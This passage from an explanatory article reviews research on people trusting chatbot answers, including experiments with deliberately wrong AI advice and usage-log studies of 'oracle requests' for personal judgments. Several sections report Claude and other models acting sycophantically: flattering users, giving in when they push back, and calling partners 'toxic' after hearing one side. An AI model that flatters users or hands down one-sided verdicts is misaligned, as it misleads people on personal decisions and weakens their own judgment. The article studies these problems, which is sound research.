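| Does this program do what I asked? | Running it on test cases | Usually minutes |
| What does this new enzyme do? | Laboratory experiments | Much time and money |
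| Does this text mean that she is upset? | Asking her | A possibly awkward conversation |
| Would Ben be happier alone in five years? | None at present | Waiting would reveal only one of the two futures |

The check has to be independent of the answer, which rules out asking the same chatbot whether it is sure, or asking a second one that may share its mistakes. It also has to cover the whole claim. Running a program on a few cases can miss a bug that appears only in other cases, and a link to a real web page helps only if the page supports what the chatbot wrote.

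The last two rows are oracle requests, and none of the error rates above applies to them. Researchers need an answer key to calculate a hallucination rate. Nobody has one for Ben's relationship, so nobody can say whether ChatGPT gets such questions wrong 4% of the time or 59%. A good record on law, health and software is some evidence that a model will describe the considerations sensibly, but much weaker evidence that its verdict is right, because the test contained no questions about what one particular person should do.

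## Experiments on fluency, confidence and trust

Critics of the oracle framing say that people believe chatbots' mistakes because the answers are well written and sound confident. Experimenters can test this by controlling what a chatbot says and measuring how people respond. Several teams have shown that people often trust wrong answers, but it has been harder to work out which feature of the answers is responsible.

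### Film questions with wrong advice

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. All of them could decline to answer, and some also had access to advice from an AI. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would make things up. One reply described Agatha's hair in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* as finger waves, although she wears it in a braid around her head.

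People almost stopped saying "I don't know" when AI advice was available. In the table, "paid" means participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, unpaid | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
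| 1b, unpaid | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In experiment 1a, participants who wanted advice queried the AI live, and it failed to respond about 10% of the time. The later experiments used replies that the researchers had recorded. In experiment 4, the advice appeared automatically, as AI summaries do above search results, and the effect was about as large as when people had to ask for it.

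The best-known figures in Constantin (2026), *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, come from different sets of participants. The fall in "I don't know" responses from 44% to 3% comes from experiment 1b. The fall in accuracy from 27% to 9% combines the unpaid groups in experiments 2, 3 and 4. The rise in confidence from 30% to 76% comes from the unpaid groups in experiment 2, the only experiment that measured confidence. In that experiment, people said "I don't know" only 17% of the time even without AI, perhaps because having to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess.

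All but two of the 18 recorded replies were wrong. One described the turtle in the film *Momo* as green, which the researchers accepted as correct, and another gave the football team white uniforms with blue trim, which was partly right. Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 6%, or 11% with credit for the uniforms. Unpaid participants with AI scored between 7% and 11%, about the same as if they had copied the replies. Since people without AI got more than a quarter of the questions right, some of those with AI must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

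### What paying for accuracy changed

Payment made people somewhat more careful. Among participants with AI, it raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points in each of the three experiments that offered it. When participants had to request the AI's advice, the paid ones did so less often. In experiment 3, they requested it for 4.5 of the six questions on average, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants. In experiment 4, participants couldn't avoid the advice, but payment still doubled their accuracy, so the paid ones must have disregarded the advice more often.

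Payment was less effective at restoring "I don't know" responses. With AI available, it raised them by about 6 points in experiments 3 and 4, and had no significant effect in experiment 2, where the researchers explained the payments only once, at the start. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would have less effect on people with AI than on people without it, but they did not find this in any experiment.

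Overconfidence could cost participants money under these rules. In experiment 2, paid participants with AI were right 17% of the time and wrong 81% of the time, losing an average of 6.4 cents per question. Those without AI lost an average of 1.2 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

### What deliberately wrong advice cannot show

Because the advice was almost always wrong, these experiments can't show whether people are worse off for consulting AI in ordinary life. Someone who would get 27% of such questions right without help should copy any more accurate source, and should say "I don't know" less often when a good source is available. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried their questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed to identify the car that Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*, but they were often right about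 the other films. People who were used to models like these had some reason to trust the advice, even though following it in the experiment almost always gave them a wrong answer.

The researchers connect their results to what Walter Quattrociocchi, one of the three, calls epistemia, the tendency to accept an AI's output without verifying it because it is plausible and well formed. The results fit this idea but don't establish it. People might have stopped saying "I don't know" because they trusted AI in general, because having an answer ready made it easier to commit to one, or because fluent wording hid signs that the answer might be wrong. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

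### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used an AI that was right about half the time so they could measure both the benefits and the harms of consulting it. Their 1,372 participants worked on puzzles that tempt people into a particular wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, and hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

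In the first experiment, people consulted the assistant on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80%. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or reasoning. They distinguish it from offloading, in which people hand a specific task to a tool such as a calculator but keep thinking about the problem.

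The 80% figure overstates how much people surrendered, because the assistant's wrong answers were ones that people tend to give anyway. The change in accuracy is a better measure. People solved 45.8% of the puzzles without AI, 71.0% with an assistant set to be right, and 31.5% with one set to be wrong. The last two figures include puzzles on which people didn't use the assistant.

Access to the assistant therefore helped slightly overall, even though it was wrong half the time. If it is right on a share *a* of the puzzles, having it makes no difference to average accuracy when

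71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*) = 45.8

which gives *a* ≈ 0.36. An assistant that was right 90% of the time would raise accuracy to about 67%, if people responded to it in the same way. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

However, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether the assistant was right. In the first experiment, confidence averaged 77% with the assistant and 65% without, and it did not fall significantly as the number of wrong replies increased. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and they were about as confident when the assistant was set to be wrong as when it was set to be right.

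The third experiment also tested a remedy. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20% for the others, and followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious. The experiment doesn't show whether the money or the feedback helped, because participants received both, and people who ask a chatbot for facts at home usually get neither.

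### Confident wording and longer explanations

These experiments show that people follow wrong advice, but don't compare different ways of wording it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared wordings in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They compared these ratings with the model's confidence, which they took from its output probabilities and did not show to participants.

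One comparison concerned calibration. The researchers sorted the answers into groups by the confidence people had in them, and calculated

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group × |average confidence − share correct|)

If someone gives 20 answers a 90% chance of being right and 12 of them are, the gap is 30 percentage points. If they give 20 others a 60% chance and 10 are right, the gap is 10 points. The calibration error is the average of the two, 20 points. In the experiments, people's calibration error was much larger than the models'. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people were overconfident in the answers.

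The other comparison measured how well people and models could tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random right answer and a random wrong one, the models gave the right one a higher probability 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations were more confident in the right one only 59% or 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but the wording of the explanations conveyed little of it. That information is a modest form of latent knowledge about the model's own reliability.

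In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models rewrite their explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure, at three different lengths. The shortest versions contained little more than "I am sure that the answer is [A]" or "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", so they differed only in the confidence they expressed. People trusted the confident versions much more. Of the causes considered here, confident wording is therefore the one whose effect has been best isolated.

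People also trusted long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words depending on the model, more than short ones of 24 to 34 words, and short ones more than a bare statement of about nine words. But the long versions didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment varied length separately from stated confidence, but the longer versions also gave more reasons, so people might have responded to those rather than to the number of words. Testing explanations padded without new reasons would separate the two effects.

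Wording that matched the model's actual confidence narrowed both gaps. The researchers showed this by selecting the ratings people had given when wording and confidence happened to match, so they did not test a chatbot that adjusted its wording as it went along.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also chose their own answers, but these were no more accurate when the wording matched. Most participants didn't know the subjects well enough to correct a doubtful answer. When they chose a different answer from the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

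### Friendliness

Liao and Sundar (2026), in *Chat but Verify*, tested whether a conversational style makes false health claims more believable. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a list and got false information in either a more or a less conversational style. One of the claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

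People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. Liao and Sundar explain this with what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments or detect emotions. People seem less likely to make this assumption about a conversational assistant. The researchers assigned the style at random, so it probably caused the difference in credibility, though a conversational style can combine several things, such as warmth and informality.

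Warmth alone seems to have a narrower effect. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and either a warm or a neutral chatbot that answered three correctly and three incorrectly. One question asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot told some participants that it was the *Anopheles* mosquito. When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with it more often if it was warm.

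Yazan and colleagues review earlier studies of warmth, which had mixed results. In one study, warmth didn't make people more willing to accept a chatbot. In another, people trusted an extroverted financial adviser more, even though it gave them worse guidance.

### Fluency has not been isolated

The critics originally complained about fluency, but of the proposed causes of trust, it has the weakest evidence. The advice on films and puzzles was always fluent, so those experiments can't show whether people would have trusted the same claims less in clumsy prose. Yazan and colleagues cite a study by Anderl and colleagues, in which people found information more credible in a conversation than in static text such as a Wikipedia article, and were worse at noticing inaccuracies in the conversation. But Wikipedia is fluent too, so that result is better evidence about conversation than about fluency.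 Yazan and colleagues also describe users who thought a chatbot was more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". This suggests that fluency matters, but the users could have meant the content as much as the style.

A direct test of whether fluency causes misplaced trust would give people the same wrong answer in polished and in awkward English, with the same length, friendliness and stated confidence. Until someone runs this test, fluency remains a plausible explanation, and some of the effect that critics attribute to it may come from confident wording or length.

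### Intelligence and feelings

People might also trust a chatbot because they think it has a mind. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning and planning, and ten experience, such as fear and happiness. Participants also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answers after seeing what they thought was ChatGPT's choice.

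People who considered ChatGPT more intelligent took its advice much more often, while those who credited it with more feelings took it slightly less often. A separate rating of consciousness also had a slight negative correlation with taking advice (−0.10), with strong evidence against a positive one. Yet people who thought ChatGPT might be conscious were more likely to say that they trusted its advice in general, so stated trust doesn't always predict whether people take advice.

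These are correlations, so they don't show that believing in a chatbot's intelligence makes people follow its advice. But they suggest that someone can treat a chatbot as an authority on facts without thinking that it feels anything. Results from questions about population may not apply to questions about relationships, where a person might care much more about whether an adviser can feel.

The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right 62% of the time, almost exactly as often as people's own first answers. When the advice contradicted their first answer, participants switched 58% of the time, which left their overall accuracy almost unchanged at 63%. Switching therefore did little harm on average, but participants were deferring to a supposed AI that was no more accurate than they were.

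### People who ignore good advice

Not everyone trusts AI too much. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, about a third of the participants consulted the assistant once or never, and they were about as accurate as people without AI. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research on advice, which found that people typically move only about a third of the way from their own estimate toward an adviser's, though moving further would make them more accurate.

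People who consider themselves experts are particularly likely to discount advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to ignore correct AI advice, especially if it contradicted their first diagnosis. In another study it describes, radiologists in two of three departments stopped using an AI's recommendations because they found them too burdensome to consider.

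Wolczynski and colleagues then tested whether people would give more weight to advice from an AI that sometimes withholds it. Participants made a series of personal finance decisions and never learned whether they were right. One group got AI advice on every decision. The other group got advice on only some decisions and knew that the AI was selective. The advice was always sound, and the researchers withheld it at random, so neither group got better advice.

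People who rated their own expertise highly were more willing to accept the selective AI's advice, while those who rated it low tended to be less willing. When the advice was constant, the self-rated experts accepted less of it as the task went on, even though nothing was wrong with it. The researchers attribute this decline to the effort of repeatedly comparing the advice with one's own judgment, an effort the selective AI seems to have reduced.

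This matters for chatbots that decline to answer when unsure, as some of the models with low hallucination rates do. People with little confidence in their own knowledge might trust such a model's answers less, and so lose some of the benefit of its caution. The experiment can't show how large that loss would be, because its AI declined to answer at random.

### Warnings, sources and checks

Designers can also try to make people check an answer before relying on it. Liao and Sundar showed some participants a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others got a button to check whether evidence supported the reply, and using it was optional for some and compulsory for the rest. The remaining participants got neither the icon nor the button.

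The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those who had a choice did so, according to McVerry. People who choose to check may have been more skeptical from the start, so comparing them with people who don't click can exaggerate the button's effect. Compulsory checking avoids this problem. But all the health information was false, so any loss of trust looked like an improvement. A good tool should also preserve trust in true answers, and testing this would require both true and false claims.

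*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* reports an experiment in which 1,417 people in Germany saw AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections, with and without disclaimers and cited sources. Neither feature significantly increased the probability that people would choose to verify the answer.

Participants in Yazan and colleagues' experiment could look things up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some checked every answer, even the correct ones, because they assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot, while others never checked. Their existing trust in chatbots explained these differences better than the properties of the answers did. When the chatbot was wrong, people who understood chatbots better were more accurate.

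People who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while people who searched the web did not. This doesn't necessarily contradict Ceron's warning that different chatbots make the same mistakes, because the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers themselves, so a second AI was not especially likely to repeat them. The people who consulted another AI may also have differed from the others in ways that made them more accurate.

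Expressing uncertainty is another option. Wolczynski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but...", reduced people's reliance on wrong answers. Participants answered medical questions and could also search the web. Yazan and colleagues report that people with AI were still less accurate overall than people without it.

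## What usage logs show about oracle requests

The experiments on trust gave people questions with right answers. Usage logs record what people choose to ask chatbots, including questions like Ben's, whose answers nobody can grade. Cheng and colleagues developed a way to identify oracle requests in such logs and applied it to more than 200,000 messages. They also tested what leads people to make these requests and whether developers could make chatbots answer less like oracles.

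### The work that older oracles left to people

Cheng and colleagues worry that chatbots do the interpreting that people had to do themselves when they consulted Delphi or flipped a coin. Visitors to Delphi did some of the work before they got an answer, because they had to travel there and formulate a question. The researchers also cite evidence that writing about a difficult experience improves well-being by helping the writer form a coherent explanation.

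When a question leaves something out, a chatbot tends to fill in the missing part and answer instead of asking what the user meant. It will also keep analyzing the motives of a user's partner for as long as the user likes, which may encourage rumination.

This contrast favors the older oracles a little too much. A visitor to Delphi could also obey the priestess without much thought, and people disappointed by a chatbot's answer can realize what they wanted, just as they can after a coin toss.

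### Four kinds of oracle request

Cheng and colleagues distinguish four tasks that people bring to a chatbot. For each task, a user can ask the model for the result (an oracle role) or for material to use in their own thinking (a non-oracle role).

| Task | Oracle role | Example | Non-oracle role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter | "Why do I keep procrastinating?" | Contextualizer | "List common reasons for procrastination" |
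| Judging what is right or fair | Evaluator | "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" | Deliberator | "What factors might shape whether my manager's criticism was fair?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker | "What should my fitness goals be?" | Strategist | "What are some approaches for identifying fitness goals?" |
| Expressing oneself | Ghost-writer | "Write a text telling her I can't make it." | Editor | "Can you make my email more concise" |

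The scheme excludes factual questions, code, translation, fiction and business writing. It also excludes messages in which people only describe their feelings, because researchers can't tell from the message whether they are hoping for advice.

An oracle request in this sense doesn't show that the user sees the chatbot as an oracle. Someone who asks what their fitness goals should be might think the chatbot is all-knowing, or might just want a suggestion to argue with. When the researchers asked 52 regular users why they took personal questions to AI, 81% said it was available when they needed it, 65% said it was faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% said it felt less judgmental. People can give all of these reasons without believing that a chatbot knows everything or should have the last word.

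### What people asked

Cheng and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro label messages from three sources. The first, WildChat, is a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The second, ThoughtTrace, is a smaller, more recent collection covering more than 20 models. For the third, 52 people donated their ChatGPT or Claude histories through a tool that gave the researchers only the labels and usage statistics, not the conversations. In the table, a personal question is any message that fits one of the eight roles.

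| Source | Period | Messages labeled | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | April 2023 to May 2024 | 60,376 | 18% |
| ThoughtTrace | 2026 | 8,526 | 38% |
| Donated histories | December 2022 to August 2026 | 140,834 | 22% |

The researchers calculated the WildChat figure after filtering out messages with nothing personal or subjective in them. Personal questions made up a much smaller share of the whole collection.

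In WildChat and ThoughtTrace, more than 90% of messages asking for help with interpretations or judgments were oracle requests. The share was about 45% for messages about choosing what to do. For personal writing, it was 56% in WildChat and 52% in ThoughtTrace.

The definitions probably inflate the 90% figure somewhat. "Why do I keep procrastinating?" counts as an oracle request, but someone who would rather work out the answer alone might ask "What causes procrastination?", which could be classed as factual and left out of the count. People who want material for their own thinking often don't need to mention themselves. So the figure doesn't mean that people hand over nine out of ten of their personal judgments.

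### Are oracle requests becoming more common?

In WildChat, oracle requests did not change significantly as a share of personal questions over 14 months, although requests for interpretations and evaluations became more common and requests for strategy became less common. The donated histories cover a longer period and show a clearer change. Cheng and colleagues compared each person with their own earlier behavior and found that the odds of a personal question being an oracle request rose by about 40% a year. For someone who began at 50%, the share would be about 58% after one year and 66% after two.

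As a share of all messages, however, oracle requests stayed roughly flat. Each year the donors sent about twice as many messages and 2.27 times as many oracle requests, so they were making far more oracle requests mainly because they were using chatbots more for everything. Someone who sent 1,000 messages one year, including 100 oracle requests, would have sent about 2,020 the next year, including 227. That would raise the share from 10% to 11%, a change too small for the study to distinguish from no change.

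The trend in oracle requests also depends on whether ghost-writing is counted. Donors asked for ghost-writing less over time, and when the two writing roles are excluded, the remaining oracle requests grew as a share of all messages. One reason to exclude writing is that someone who has already decided to cancel dinner gives up little judgment by letting a chatbot word the message.

In ThoughtTrace, oracle requests were more common among men, people aged 34 or under and people who used AI at least weekly. The donors showed a similar pattern by age, but with only 52 people it fell just short of statistical significance.

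### How far to trust the labels and the sample

Two people independently labeled 219 of the messages, chosen so that rare roles would appear. One person's labels matched Gemini's on 72% of them, and the other's on 74%, which is good for a choice among nine labels. Of the 120 messages that Gemini had labeled as oracle requests of any kind, each person agreed on 94.

Gemini was much less accurate on the Interpreter role. Of the 30 messages it labeled Interpreter, one person agreed with only 9 and the other with 14. They moved many of the rest to Evaluator, which is also an oracle role, so these errors affect the overall count of oracle requests less than the count for each role. But requests for interpretation grew fastest in the donated data, and that finding depends on Gemini's least accurate label. A constant error rate would not create a trend by itself, but labeling errors could if people's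 style of writing to chatbots changed and Gemini mislabeled the newer style more often.

The donors were also an unusual group. To qualify, they had to use ChatGPT or Claude regularly for personal matters and have had more than 50 conversations with a chatbot. Of the 932 people who started the survey, 139 qualified and only 52 finished. Companies also replaced the models several times over the years the donors' histories cover, so Cheng and colleagues can't separate changes in the users from changes in the chatbots.

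### What users believe they ask for

Before uploading their histories, the donors ranked the ways they had used AI over the previous six months. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role. Random picks among the eight roles would have produced six or seven correct answers.

People's mistakes about their own usage mostly made them look more independent than they were. They put an oracle role in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time when it was among their three most common, compared with 19% for non-oracle roles. As a group, they ranked asking for decisions third, though it came first, and deliberation second, though it came second to last.

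The survey's wording may explain part of this. It described deliberation as using AI to "Help me get more information to make a judgment". Someone who had looked up mortgage rates before choosing a loan could truthfully select that option, but the labeling would exclude their messages because they were factual questions. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the donors may have understood the roles differently from how the model applied them.

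The tool then showed the donors charts of their own use, and 92% agreed that they were accurate. Forer's students were also satisfied with descriptions of themselves, so agreement alone is weak evidence. But the donors could at least check the charts against the examples included from their own conversations.

Many participants were surprised, and one reported feeling "a little gross". Nineteen said they intended to make fewer oracle requests, but the researchers did not follow up to see whether they did. The charts labeled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and the unflattering first label may have influenced these responses. Asked how they would like an AI to answer personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance of direction and support for their own judgment, 22 leaned toward help in reaching their own conclusion, and 6 leaned toward being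 told what to do.

### Do people ask a person the same way?

In an experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people made oracle requests more often when they were told they were talking to an AI than when they were told they were talking to a person. The 520 participants discussed a decision they were unsure about, such as whether to apply for a job that felt like a stretch. About half were told their partner was an AI, and the rest that it was another participant. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of the messages to the AI and 11.1% of those to the supposed person. In the AI group, 65% of people made at least one, compared with 51% in the other group.

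The supposed person was also an AI. The researchers used the same three models in both groups, but in one group they told the models to play a human participant. The two groups therefore got different replies, which could have caused some of the gap between them. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked at each participant's second message, which came after a single reply. The gap remained, at 16.9% against 7.9%, though even one reply might show whether a partner seems willing to make decisions. It also remained when the researchers left out 68 people who had found it hard to believe that their partner was human.

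*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) avoided the deception by using real human advisers. Participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People asked the AI for advice more than they asked the human advisers, which supports the finding by Cheng and colleagues. Participants also rated the AI as more trustworthy, by 5.64 to 4.35 on a seven-point scale. Only 64% of those who had talked to a person believed that they had, but the main results were the same among only those who believed it.

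These differences may partly reflect how much effort the advisers put in. The AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and was far more likely to give reasons. People may ask more of an adviser that puts in more effort, regardless of how much they think it knows.

Habit could matter too. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people spent a week asking chatbots for advice. Afterward they were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert, even after the researchers controlled for their initial comfort.

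### Asking for a decision and following it

A log shows that someone asked for a decision, but usually not what they did next. In the lottery experiment, people preferred the AI's advice, but there were no statistically significant differences in how much the groups gave. Donations averaged £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and the advice could also have led some people to give more and others less, leaving the average unchanged.

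Where the AI suggested an amount, its suggestions averaged £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model without a conversation, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tries. They think the model adapted to the user's perspective in conversation. If so, the amount that a user took for the chatbot's judgment partly reflected the user's own.

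The experiment by Cheng and colleagues suggests the same thing. Participants made more oracle requests to the AI than to the supposed person, but they didn't change their minds more after talking to it. Across the whole sample, people who made at least one oracle request changed their minds more than people who made none. The answers may have persuaded them, or undecided people may be more likely to ask.

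Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute study which found that people were very likely to adopt an AI's guidance, even when the stakes were high. The number of oracle requests is a poor estimate of how many decisions chatbots make for people, but this finding suggests that users often follow the advice they get.

### Larger studies of ChatGPT and Claude

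AI companies can study far more conversations than outside researchers can, but they are reporting on their own products. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified messages from about 1.1 million conversations. It counted 49% of messages as asking for information or clarification, 40% as asking ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% as expressing views or feelings. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. People were sending ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so 1.9% would be about 50 million a day.

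These categories can't be used to count oracle requests. "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" and the more neutral question of what might make the criticism fair would both count as asking. A request for fitness goals would probably fall under practical guidance, the most common topic, rather than personal reflection. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) extends the record to September 2026, but it still divides messages into asking, doing and expressing.

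Anthropic used a definition closer to an oracle request. It counted conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives, which made up about 6% of roughly 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. An automatic classifier labeled Claude sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when people pushed back on what Claude told them, compared with 9% when they didn't.

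Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a model to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential to distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or take over actions that ought to express their own values. Each kind appeared in severe form in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

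Some patterns in the usage logs look like repeated oracle requests. Some users asked Claude "what should I say" and sent the romantic messages it wrote with few or no changes. Others asked who was right in a quarrel, and Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side. The beliefs Claude risked distorting were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling, which Claude could not observe.

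Sharma and colleagues also looked for users who treated Claude as an authority over them, with remarks such as "you know better than me". This is closer to the full oracle framing than asking Claude for a decision. Severe cases were rare, but among conversations with the potential to disempower the user, those with stronger deference to Claude showed more signs that the user had been disempowered.

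The 8% figure measures disempowerment potential, not how many of these users Claude harmed. By the same definition, a doctor's appointment has disempowerment potential, because the patient depends on the doctor's knowledge. The researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values in only 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in all. Some of these users regretted sending messages that Claude had written, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". The true number is probably higher, since few people would go back to a chatbot to report a regret.

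The ratings are also rough. The model's rating was within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but there were only four levels, so two raters choosing at random would agree that closely 62.5% of the time. A difference of one level can decide whether a conversation counts as moderate.

The studies arrive at very different percentages largely because they counted different things:

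| Study | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | ChatGPT messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude conversations asking what to do in one's personal life | about 6% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Oracle requests among all the donors' messages in the latest period | 13% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |

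The donors' 13% is the least representative of these figures, because the researchers recruited people who used chatbots for personal matters.

### Does the chatbot's manner invite oracle requests?

Cheng and colleagues also analyzed a three-week experiment in which 1,015 people talked regularly to one of three chatbots. A sycophantic chatbot affirmed what they said, another challenged it, and a balanced one did neither. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one.

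The differences are small, but the researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the chatbots' behavior probably caused them. Flattery alone can't explain them, because the challenging chatbot had the same effect. The flattering and challenging chatbots both took a side more readily than the balanced one, which may have encouraged people to ask for more verdicts. The number of requests did not grow significantly faster with one chatbot than with another over the three weeks.

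### Making answers less oracular

If chatbots encourage oracle requests by taking sides, developers might reduce those requests by changing how the chatbots answer. Cheng and colleagues call an answer oracular if it supplies the interpretation, decision or script directly. An oracular answer to "Should I do a PhD?" would recommend doing one, with or without evidence. A non-oracular answer could still be specific and helpful, for example by describing what PhD programs involve or helping the user think about what they want.

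In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help people think through questions like whether to leave a partner, instead of answering them. When the researchers compared seven models in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave the most oracular answers. They used its developer interface and asked many kinds of personal questions, so ChatGPT may behave differently when someone asks about a breakup.

The simplest remedy was a sentence in the prompt saying that the user wanted to figure the matter out alone. This consistently made the answers less oracular, according to the model that judged them. Saying that the user wanted a fast answer made them more oracular. When the researchers let each model choose the user's goal, the three large commercial models chose a fast answer 47% to 58% of the time. A general instruction to consider the user's long-term goals did not help.

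The researchers also retrained four small open models with direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. In each pair, Gemini wrote the preferred answer, which was less oracular than the other. The retraining worked about as well as the prompts.

With both methods, the models that became least oracular got lower marks from a separate model that scores answers for quality. The retrained models asked more clarifying questions, for example, and the scoring model seems to have rated that as less helpful. Developers who train chatbots to earn high scores of this kind may therefore be training them to act as oracles.

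People's preferences were less clear. The researchers showed 198 people pairs of answers, one from an original model and one from its retrained version. People asked only which answer they preferred chose the less oracular one 46% of the time. Those told to imagine that they wanted to reason about the situation themselves chose it 53% of the time. The instruction made a real difference, but 53% is not significantly more than half. Retraining may have made the answers worse in other ways, hiding some of the benefit. The researchers did not test whether reading the less oracular answers led anyone to think more carefully or make a better decision.

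Sharma and colleagues found a similar conflict between what users like and what may be good for them. Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. They gave one much less often than average when the conversation showed that someone had already acted on Claude's words and regretted it.

Anthropic has tried to reduce sycophancy instead. It trained Claude Opus 4.7 on invented relationship problems, including ones in which the user pushes back or gives a lot of one-sided detail. Anthropic tested models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. The two models also differed in other ways, so Anthropic can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training.

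A less sycophantic chatbot can still act as an oracle. One user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. An earlier Claude model changed its answer when the user objected, but Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, though the user had described anxious thoughts elsewhere in the conversation. Opus 4.7's answer is better because it uses what the user had said and doesn't give in to pressure, but it is still a verdict. Another user asked Claude Mythos Preview to estimate their intelligence from their writing, and it declined, saying it had too little information.

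## Interviews and case reports of people who take answers as revelation

Interviews and case reports show what people make of chatbots' answers, which usage logs rarely do, but they cover far fewer people. Some of these people consult chatbots as fortune-tellers, often without fully believing in it. Others became convinced that a chatbot had revealed a mission or a scientific breakthrough to them, and several ended up in the hospital. These people were looking for latent knowledge about themselves and their future, or about things that nobody had yet written down.

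### Fortune-telling by chatbot in China

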